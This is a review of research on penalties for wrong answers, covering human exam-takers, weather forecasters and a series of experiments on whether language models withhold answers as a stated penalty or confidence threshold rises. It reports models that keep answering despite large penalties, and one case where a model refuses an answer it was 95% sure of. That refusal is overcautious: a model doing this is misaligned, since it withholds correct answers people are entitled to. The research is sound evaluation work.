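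In the largest of these studies, *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) worked with the organizers of a mathematics contest in Madrid and analyzed 9,906 tests from 2016 to 2018. Every question had five options. A correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the other 12. Compared with a blank, an answer to one of the last 12 questions gained 4 points or lost 1, the same incentive as L = 0.25.

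Girls left more blanks than boys, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely contestants differ), even in the first part, where a blank could never help. In the second part, which rewarded blanks, the gap widened by another 0.14. Girls' scores were already 0.21 standard deviations lower than boys', and the reward for blanks added 0.05 to that difference. In a ranking of about 1,000 contestants, girls already trailed by 51 places, and the reward put them roughly 10 places further behind. The effect came from the stronger contestants, who had the most to gain from answering. The researchers found no significant difference among the weaker ones.

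They conclude that risk aversion explains most of the gap. They measured risk aversion by asking contestants how sure they had been before answering when a blank was worth a point. That is close to asking how many blanks they left, so it's not surprising that their replies predicted the number of blanks.

Researchers disagree about whether penalties for wrong answers harm women's results. Funk and Perrone's *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (2016) reports a field experiment with more than 500 microeconomics students in Spain, in which the questions that carried a penalty on a final exam were randomly varied. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion changed how students answered but not their overall scores. In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) estimated from Turkish university entrance exams that women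 and able students are significantly more risk-averse, but that this has little effect on scores. They defend negative marking because it reduces guessing and so makes scores considerably more accurate.

The results agree more on how students behave than on how their marks change. Students leave more questions blank when wrong answers are penalised, women usually more than men. They lose few marks by doing so because the penalties are small. At L = 0.25, a student who skips a question she is 30% sure of gives up only an eighth of a point on average. None of these exams shows what people would do at L = 99, where the same aversion to risk could stop someone who is almost certainly right from answering.

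Students also leave some questions blank because of the answer format. On an ordinary exam, a student who can rule out two options can show it only by guessing. Under elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong and earn partial credit. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that the share of students leaving at least one blank was on average 28.3% lower with this method than with negative marking, though grades did not rise.

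### Certainty-based marking

Another remedy is to let students say how sure they are. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), developed a scheme in which students attach a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 to each answer. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide to the version in that teaching software, gives these marks:

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark at credence p |
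|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Level 2 beats level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, so when p is above 2/3. Level 3 beats level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, so when p is above 80%. The break-even formula gives the same thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so L = 2 and t = 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 and loses 4, so L = 4 and t = 80%.

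A doubtful student can choose level 1 and lose nothing if she is wrong, so the penalty of 6 gives her no reason to leave the question blank. She also has no reason to overstate her confidence. At a credence of 60%, she expects 0.6 marks from level 1 and −0.6 from level 3. In Schervish's terms, the rule puts all its weight on two thresholds, so a student who is 81% sure and one who is 99.9% sure both choose level 3.

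UCL has used the scheme in exams that count. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. According to *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, students find the scheme intuitively easy to use, and it spares them from having to decide whether to answer. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that it makes exam scores statistically more reliable. Most of this evidence comes from the scheme's inventor. A risk-averse student may also still understate her certainty. The student in the earlier table, for example, would choose level 3 only once she was about 89% sure.

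### Forecasters who can't stay silent

Weather forecasters have to publish a forecast every day, so fear of one kind of error can be seen in what they publish. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. *The Signal and the Noise* (Nate Silver, 2012) reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it historically rained only about 5% of the time. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 5% would minimize expected loss by publishing 20% if a Brier rule multiplied the loss by 4.75 on days when it rained.

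Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places. They also found an overall bias towards rain, but near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. They traced the poor calibration at the extremes to the channel's forecasting procedure, so fear of complaints may not explain all of the bias.

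Severe-weather warnings are closer to the yes/no alarm. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If forecasters are calibrated and warn whenever the probability of a tornado passes a fixed threshold, that threshold must be below 25%, so they treat a miss as more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That seems modest for a tornado, unless false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

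Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Holding other factors constant, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

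Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to report taking protective action. Casualty records come from real tornadoes, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Survey respondents are asked directly about their response, but they may not describe their own behaviour accurately.

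## Do language models withhold more answers as the stated penalty grows?

Exams rarely deduct much for a wrong answer, because the students have something to lose. An experimenter can tell a language model in the prompt that a wrong answer will lose it 100 points, but the model has nothing real at stake. These experiments therefore test whether a model tries to maximize the stated score and can work out how.

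An ideal agent would answer fewer questions as the penalty L rose. Models adjust far less when they have to answer a question and weigh the penalty in the same response, and some hardly adjust.

### Writing the rule into the question

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that developers have been rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

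One proposal is to write the scoring rule into each question. The sample wording for a penalty of L = 1 gives the two payoffs and adds "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". Developers could add such wording to existing benchmarks and vary the penalty, which would show whether a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

A February 2026 experiment tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The penalties were L = 0, 1, 3 and 9, and the prompts expressed each one as a reward for abstaining. At L = 3, for example, a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0.75 and a wrong answer earned 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the incentive is the same as with an explicit 3-point penalty for a wrong answer.

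With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores at L = 1:

| Model | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This added safeguard helped every model, which suggests that each was still giving answers it could have recognized as doubtful.

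The models withheld more answers as the penalty grew, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by answering nothing. Negative scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers they gave at L = 3 were wrong, as were more than a tenth at L = 9.

### What a model does when guessing is free

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models, with no rule stated and then with a rule that made guessing free:

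| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, guessing free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, guessing free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt states no scoring rule, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini gets slightly more questions right than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by only 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so GPT-5-mini had been right to withhold them unless the penalty for errors was very small.

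GPT-5-mini can clearly change how often it answers, but the prompt for L = 0 told the models never to abstain, so the change may show obedience to that instruction more than a calculation about points. Models don't always obey instructions about when to abstain. In their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

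The *Nature* paper concedes that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that behaves well under a stated rule may still misjudge how much an error matters when the user doesn't say. For example, someone asking about the load limit of an elevator is unlikely to specify that the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 10,000.

### Penalties of up to 100

Two other groups raised the penalty much further and found almost no change in how often models withheld answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The prompt gave the payoffs and asked for either an answer with a confidence level or the word "ABSTAIN". The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and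 Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions that these models mostly got wrong.

As the penalty L rises from 0.1 to 100, the break-even threshold rises from 9% to 99%. But the models answered almost everything at every penalty, and the share of HLE questions they left unanswered stayed nearly flat. A second prompt told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this made little difference.

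Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't have, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty for an error. A model that lowered its stated confidence at L = 100 would be misreporting it. The models failed in deciding whether to answer. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, GPT-5-mini made the choice implied by its own stated confidence only 26% of the time.

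Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They tested the models with no penalty and then with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, told them to maximize the expected reward, and let them answer "I don't know." The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

The most extreme result came from MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. Eleven models were tested under five conditions, and none abstained in about 70,000 responses. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. A model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong averages −0.56 points per question at L = 25 and −5.06 at L = 100. Even the most accurate model would therefore have scored higher at both penalties by abstaining on every question.

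On GPQA, which is harder, some models did abstain more often as the penalty grew. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no penalty and 20.8% at L = 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. But reasoning models were not particularly responsive to the penalty compared with other models, and some were among the least responsive.

In one transcript from Mohamadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 considered the penalty and answered anyway. It was asked how much Adrien and Lylah now earn together. Four years ago, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah. His salary has since risen by 40%, and hers rose "simultaneously". The model noticed that the size of Lylah's raise was missing, considered the 5-point penalty, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then answered 99,076.92.

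The benchmark marked the model's answer wrong, but that answer is exactly the total if both salaries rose by 40%, with Adrien earning $56,000 and Lylah $43,076.92. The question or its answer key may be at fault, and such faults matter more as the penalty grows. If 1% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would average 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 points at L = 100. Faults in the benchmark may therefore cause part of the loss recorded at very high penalties, but they can't explain error rates of 20% or 30%.

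### Applying the threshold afterwards

If a model states its confidence but doesn't act on it, a program can act on it instead. Wang and colleagues counted a model's answer only if the model's stated confidence reached L/(1 + L), a threshold the model never saw.

They divided scores by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable. For a model that answers everything, this normalized score is simply its accuracy minus the break-even threshold. A model that is right 40% of the time, for instance, scores 0.40 − 0.99 = −0.59 at L = 99, which is a loss of 59 points per question on the ordinary scale. These are the results for six of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

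| Model | Average stated confidence | Normalized score, model decides | Normalized score, threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

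All ten models gained between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it.

The HLE scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because every score in the last column is still negative. A program that withheld every answer, regardless of the models' confidence, would have scored 0, which is higher than all of them. GPT-5-nano gains the most because its stated confidence is low, so nearly all its answers fall below the threshold and are withheld. Qwen3-Next gains less because it is badly overconfident, with an average gap of about 82 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

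The results on GPQA Diamond support the conclusion better. Over the same high penalties, applying the threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to 0.007 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.063 to 0.007. Both new scores are slightly above what a model would earn by withholding every answer, so stated confidence did identify some answers worth giving. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models already scored above zero when they decided for themselves whether to answer. They got nearly every question right, so answering everything was not a serious mistake.

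### When a correct answer earns nothing

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) includes a case equivalent to an infinite penalty. A wrong answer lost 1 point, while a correct answer and a refusal both earned 0, so the ratio of loss to gain was infinite. An agent with any doubt about its answer should therefore refuse, and even a certain agent gains nothing by answering.

Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused only 6–42% of GPQA questions, depending on the model. In the opposite case, where a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost nothing, the models still refused a few questions, although guessing could not have lowered their scores.

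The researchers then replaced the science questions with a choice among four indistinguishable boxes, keeping the same payoffs and wording the offer in 100 different ways. When the models could lose 1 point and gain nothing, they now refused 93–99% of the time. They could evaluate a bad gamble when the prompt contained only a gamble, but mostly failed when it also contained a question to answer.

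### Asking for the decision separately

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues split the task into three steps, which were to answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and compare the expected scores under the stated rule. They tried listing all three steps in one prompt, and also giving each step its own prompt and passing the result to the next. The table shows average scores for the six models when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. The questions came from MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

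| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not mentioned, no option to refuse | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Penalty stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Penalty stated, three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Penalty stated, three separate prompts | −0.16 | +0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the penalty and listing the steps each barely helped, but using separate prompts helped a great deal. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 with the penalty stated to −0.05 with separate prompts, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved substantially. The models explicitly calculated expected scores far more often when the decision whether to answer was made in its own prompt.

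Even so, the average score of +0.01 on MMLU is the only one higher than a model would get by withholding every answer. Separating the steps makes a model act on its confidence, but it can't correct that confidence if it is too high.

Separation also slightly lowered the models' average score on GPQA when the penalty was small. With 4 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options has an expected score of +0.25, but the models still refused some questions. In one response that Wu and colleagues reproduce, a model with 95% confidence refused to answer at L = 8 because the possible loss supposedly outweighed the gain. This reasoning accounted for the size of the penalty but not its low probability. Answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55.

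### Giving the model the threshold

An experimenter can state the confidence threshold instead of the penalty, so that the model doesn't have to calculate it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten to offer four possible answers. The prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to give that answer only if the estimate was above T%. Otherwise, it was to output "5" to request advice from an all-knowing model. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

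GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold T rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. The threshold and the model's confidence had effects of similar size on whether it answered. The researchers measured confidence beforehand, from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on other questions.

GPT-4o was far too cautious, however. With C as its confidence in percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about

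T = 1.8 × C − 97.6

An agent that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equaled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, and at 60% confidence it switched at about 10%. A later paper, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. An ideal agent would have answered every question at that threshold, because with four options its confidence in its best answer is always at least 25%.

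Google's Gemma 3 27B erred in the other direction. With the same prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At T = 100, a model should never answer, because it can't be more than 100% confident. The same is true under an infinite penalty. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at that threshold with 13 of the paraphrases, but still answered at least a fifth of them with the other seven. For their main experiment, the researchers chose a paraphrase with which Gemma always abstained at T = 100, so those results show what it can do with a favorable prompt.

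The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

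Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence and decisions were disconnected. The two results are compatible if a model uses its confidence once a prompt has made abstention a realistic option, and a numerical penalty alone often doesn't make it one. Kumaran's prompt described a comparison to carry out and offered expert advice as the alternative to answering. The basic prompt in Wang's experiment listed the payoffs, followed by an instruction to provide the best answer.

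### Why the results differ

A higher penalty should change a model's decision only when its credence lies between the old threshold and the new one. A model that is 99.9% sure of every answer should still answer everything at L = 100, so its abstention rate will be flat even if it follows the rule perfectly. Models can be this confident on easy mathematics, often justifiably. On harder questions, more credences fall between the thresholds, which may be why GPT-4o responded to the penalty on GPQA but never abstained on MedQA.

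The benchmark also affects how often a model abstains when the prompt states no scoring rule. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on PopQA, a factual benchmark that emphasizes obscure subjects, and it left only 3% unanswered and got 53% of its answers wrong. The two experiments used different prompts, which may also have contributed to the difference.

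**Rewarding abstention or penalizing errors.** Zong and colleagues told models the separate payoffs for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They found that the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on how selectively models answered. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes the models in that study as far more sensitive to this reward than to the error penalty.

Some of that difference is rational. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns a, the break-even threshold is

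t = (L + a)/(1 + L)

In Zong's main setting, L = 1 and a = 0.4, so the threshold is 70%. Raising the reward for abstaining by 0.2 moves the threshold to 80%. Raising the penalty by 0.2 moves it only to 72.7%, and the penalty would have to double to move it to 80%. An ideal agent would therefore also respond more to a change in the reward than to an equal change in the penalty.

A fairer test compares two descriptions of the same incentive, such as losing 3 points for an error and earning 75% credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues ran a small test of this kind and found that models performed similarly under both. A reward for abstaining therefore probably doesn't fully explain why their models responded to the incentive when those in the other two studies didn't. They also tested penalties only up to 9, and from L = 3 upwards their models still scored lower than they would have by always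 abstaining.

There is little evidence that newer models follow stated rules better. GPT-4o barely improved when Wu and colleagues stated a penalty of 8, never abstained on medical questions at L = 100, and abstained far too often when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a threshold of 10%. This one model showed nearly the whole range of results, so the setup must matter a great deal. Wang's models, like Kalai's, were mostly from 2025, but many were smaller versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. Kalai and colleagues used leading models from four companies, so size may account for part of the gap between the two sets of results.

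**The form of the decision.** Models responded best to the penalty when they faced a pure gamble, made the decision in a separate prompt, or were given an explicit threshold. They responded worst when they had to solve a problem, judge their own solution and apply a payoff in one response. Mohamadi and colleagues blame earlier training that rewarded any answer over none. A later section covers their attempt to change this with further training. Their explanation fits Wu's box experiment, since training on exam-style questions would encourage a model to answer questions but not to accept bad gambles.

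### Warnings and newer models

A prompt can also raise the stakes by warning of serious harm instead of stating a numerical penalty. In a test with only seven cases, *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that three models that act through software tools held back more often after an explicit warning than after a factual description of the same risk, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

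That comparison concerns whether a model acts, and it held the stakes constant, so it can't show whether a graver threat makes a model more selective about its answers. A model that stops at any alarming sentence would look cautious in such a test, even if it withheld right and wrong answers alike. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to vary how serious the threat is and check whether the withheld answers would have been right, as Zong and colleagues do by asking for a best guess after each abstention.

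The experiments that varied a numerical penalty tested no models newer than late 2025. Developers report scores that penalize errors for some later models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This is better than counting only correct answers, but a single fixed penalty can't show whether a model adjusts to the stakes or always answers when it is more than 50% sure. Both kinds of model would give the same answers at L = 1, but the second would answer far too often at L = 99.

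## When a model abstains, is it following the penalty or the wording?

A prompt that states a penalty usually also mentions abstaining. If a model abstains often under a heavy penalty, we can't tell from the abstention rate whether it weighed the penalty or only responded to the mention of abstaining.

A high abstention rate also doesn't mean that the model picks its answers well. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon gave 200 hard factual questions to the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, with a rule equivalent to a penalty of L = 3. The model abstained on 88% of them, but all 24 of its answers were wrong, so it lost 72 points. It would have lost none by abstaining on every question.

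### Three requirements

Moon argues that a model can benefit from following a stated threshold only if abstaining is an available reply, the model applies the threshold to the probability that its answer is right, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

An instruction such as "say 'I abstain' if you can't answer" supplies only the first of these, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself. To test whether a model applies the threshold, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the model's decisions change. Testing whether the model has a usable estimate requires checking which questions it answers.

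### One added line

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, served as a check.

The main comparison used 500 short factual questions. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold t and awards t points for abstaining. A second version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often models abstained.

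| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With added line, t = 50% | With added line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the 12 checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which is the same as raising L from 1 to 9, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points. When the prompt stated no rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

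A rate of 93% leaves little room to rise, but the rate without the line could have risen much further and instead fell. With the line, four of the eight other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions, so their rates also had room to rise, but they rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated the rule as a 3-point penalty, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the same threshold. They abstained on 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" without giving a threshold.

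### The monotonicity test

An agent with a credence of 80% in its answer should answer at thresholds of 50% and 75% and abstain at 90%. As the threshold rises, it may switch from answering to abstaining, but never back. No single credence is consistent with declining a question at 50% and answering it at 90%, because declining requires a credence of at most 50% and answering requires one above 90%.

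Moon applied this test at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the added line. On average, a checkpoint's decisions broke the pattern on 13.5% of questions. The share ranged from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

A model can pass the test by answering every question or by answering none, so passing proves little. OLMo 2 did well largely because it rarely abstained. With the added line, the models declined nearly every question at every threshold, so reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions.

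Unstable decisions could also cause some reversals. Moon had the released OLMo 3 respond five times to each of 100 questions at the same threshold, with some randomness in its replies, and the model made the same choice all five times on only 45 questions. But random flips should go in both directions about equally, so they don't explain why abstention fell as the threshold rose.

### Giving the model its probability

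A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Moon removed this difficulty by stating the probability in the prompt, along with the question, the model's earlier answer, and the rule. The stated probability ranged from 20% to 95%, and the model had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a model that follows the rule would give it when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. Moon measured how much more often a model gave such answers at the lower threshold, then subtracted the corresponding difference for answers that the rule treats alike at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

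A model that switches at the right places, but gradually, may score only 0.22 on this measure. So Moon also estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3, this was 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, so it rose by 13 points when the threshold rose by 40. For the released Tulu 3, it was 11%, 7% and 5%, which is far too low and fell as the threshold rose. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so for these models the test doesn't isolate the use of the threshold.

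The average score rose to 0.182 when the prompt described a quiz question without showing one, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues' models had likewise handled a bare gamble much better than an exam question. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question in the prompt. Yet when they had to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could compare a given number with a threshold, but this ability hardly affected their decisions about their own answers.

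### Which answers the models withhold

The added line did make the models selective. When the checkpoints had to answer every question, they were right 47% of the time on average. With the line, they answered 7–9% of questions and got 81–84% of those right. Moon compared this with selecting answers using the model's own judgment, made in a separate chat, of whether each answer was true. For the same number of answers, this method was not clearly more accurate than the added line.

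The models' caution was therefore useful, but it didn't change with the penalty. With the line, they averaged about +0.05 points per question at L = 1, +0.03 at L = 3 and −0.05 at L = 9. They answered too few questions when the penalty was low, and when it was high, the few answers they gave weren't accurate enough.

Without the line, it is harder to say what counts as an abstention, because a reply can discuss a question at length and never commit to an answer. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted such replies as abstentions. A simpler grader looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence and otherwise treated the reply as an answer. At t = 75%, 12.7% of replies had such a phrase in the first sentence, and only the main grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions.

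For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were undeclared, so the simpler grader recorded almost no abstentions for these models. One reasoning model in the OLMo 3 family abstained on 20% of questions according to the main grader and 1% according to the simpler one. Moon checked 240 random replies by hand, and the main grader agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of them, compared with 83.8% for the simpler one. The choice of grader also affects the monotonicity test. With the simpler grader, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints violated monotonicity on 32–54% of questions, and the other nine did so on at most 2.3%.

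### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon then tried to train the released OLMo 3 to follow the rule. For each of about 2,300 training questions, Moon estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. Moon trained the model to answer if this chance was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and a second with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table compares the share of test questions each version answered with the share it would have answered if it had followed the training rule exactly.

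| Threshold | Training rule | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| 60% | 27% | 4% | 19% |
| 75% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Two thresholds may have been too few to learn from, especially because the training rule abstained on all but 3.3% of questions at 90%.

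Training on four thresholds worked better. This version answered less often as the threshold rose, broke the monotonicity pattern on only 0.1% of questions, and scored above the always-abstain baseline at 40% and 60%, two thresholds absent from its training. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Moon trained this version only once, and on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

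The behaviour both versions learned in training was tied to one wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, and the share of questions answered rose from 1% to about 94% for the first version and from about 5% to 93% for the second. The original model answered 97% with the same line. When the prompt stated the rule as penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, the second version answered slightly more questions as the penalty grew (39%, 40% and 43%).

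Such training doesn't always fail. With the same method and two thresholds, training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score at the unseen threshold of 75% from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question.

All of Moon's results come from short factual questions and open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Model size may well affect the results. All 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline at 75% without the added line, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored +0.33. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested withheld more answers as the threshold rose.

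### Wording effects in commercial models

Zong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini, which responded much more to the presence of a reward for abstaining than to its size. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and every prompt allowed "I don't know". The model answered 85% of the questions with no reward for abstaining and 69% with a reward of 0.2. Raising the reward to 0.8 lowered this only to 65%, although the confidence at which answering breaks even rose from 60% to 90%.

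They also raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 while keeping the reward for abstaining at 0.4, which moves the break-even confidence threshold from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini answered about 69% of questions at both penalties, and more than four in ten of its answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, it averaged about −29 points per question. Abstaining every time would have averaged 0.4.

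They then returned the penalty to 1 and raised the reward for abstaining to 40. The false-answer rate fell from 42% to 28.5%, so they call the reward the stronger lever. But abstaining now earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so an ideal agent would never answer. Their reported rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

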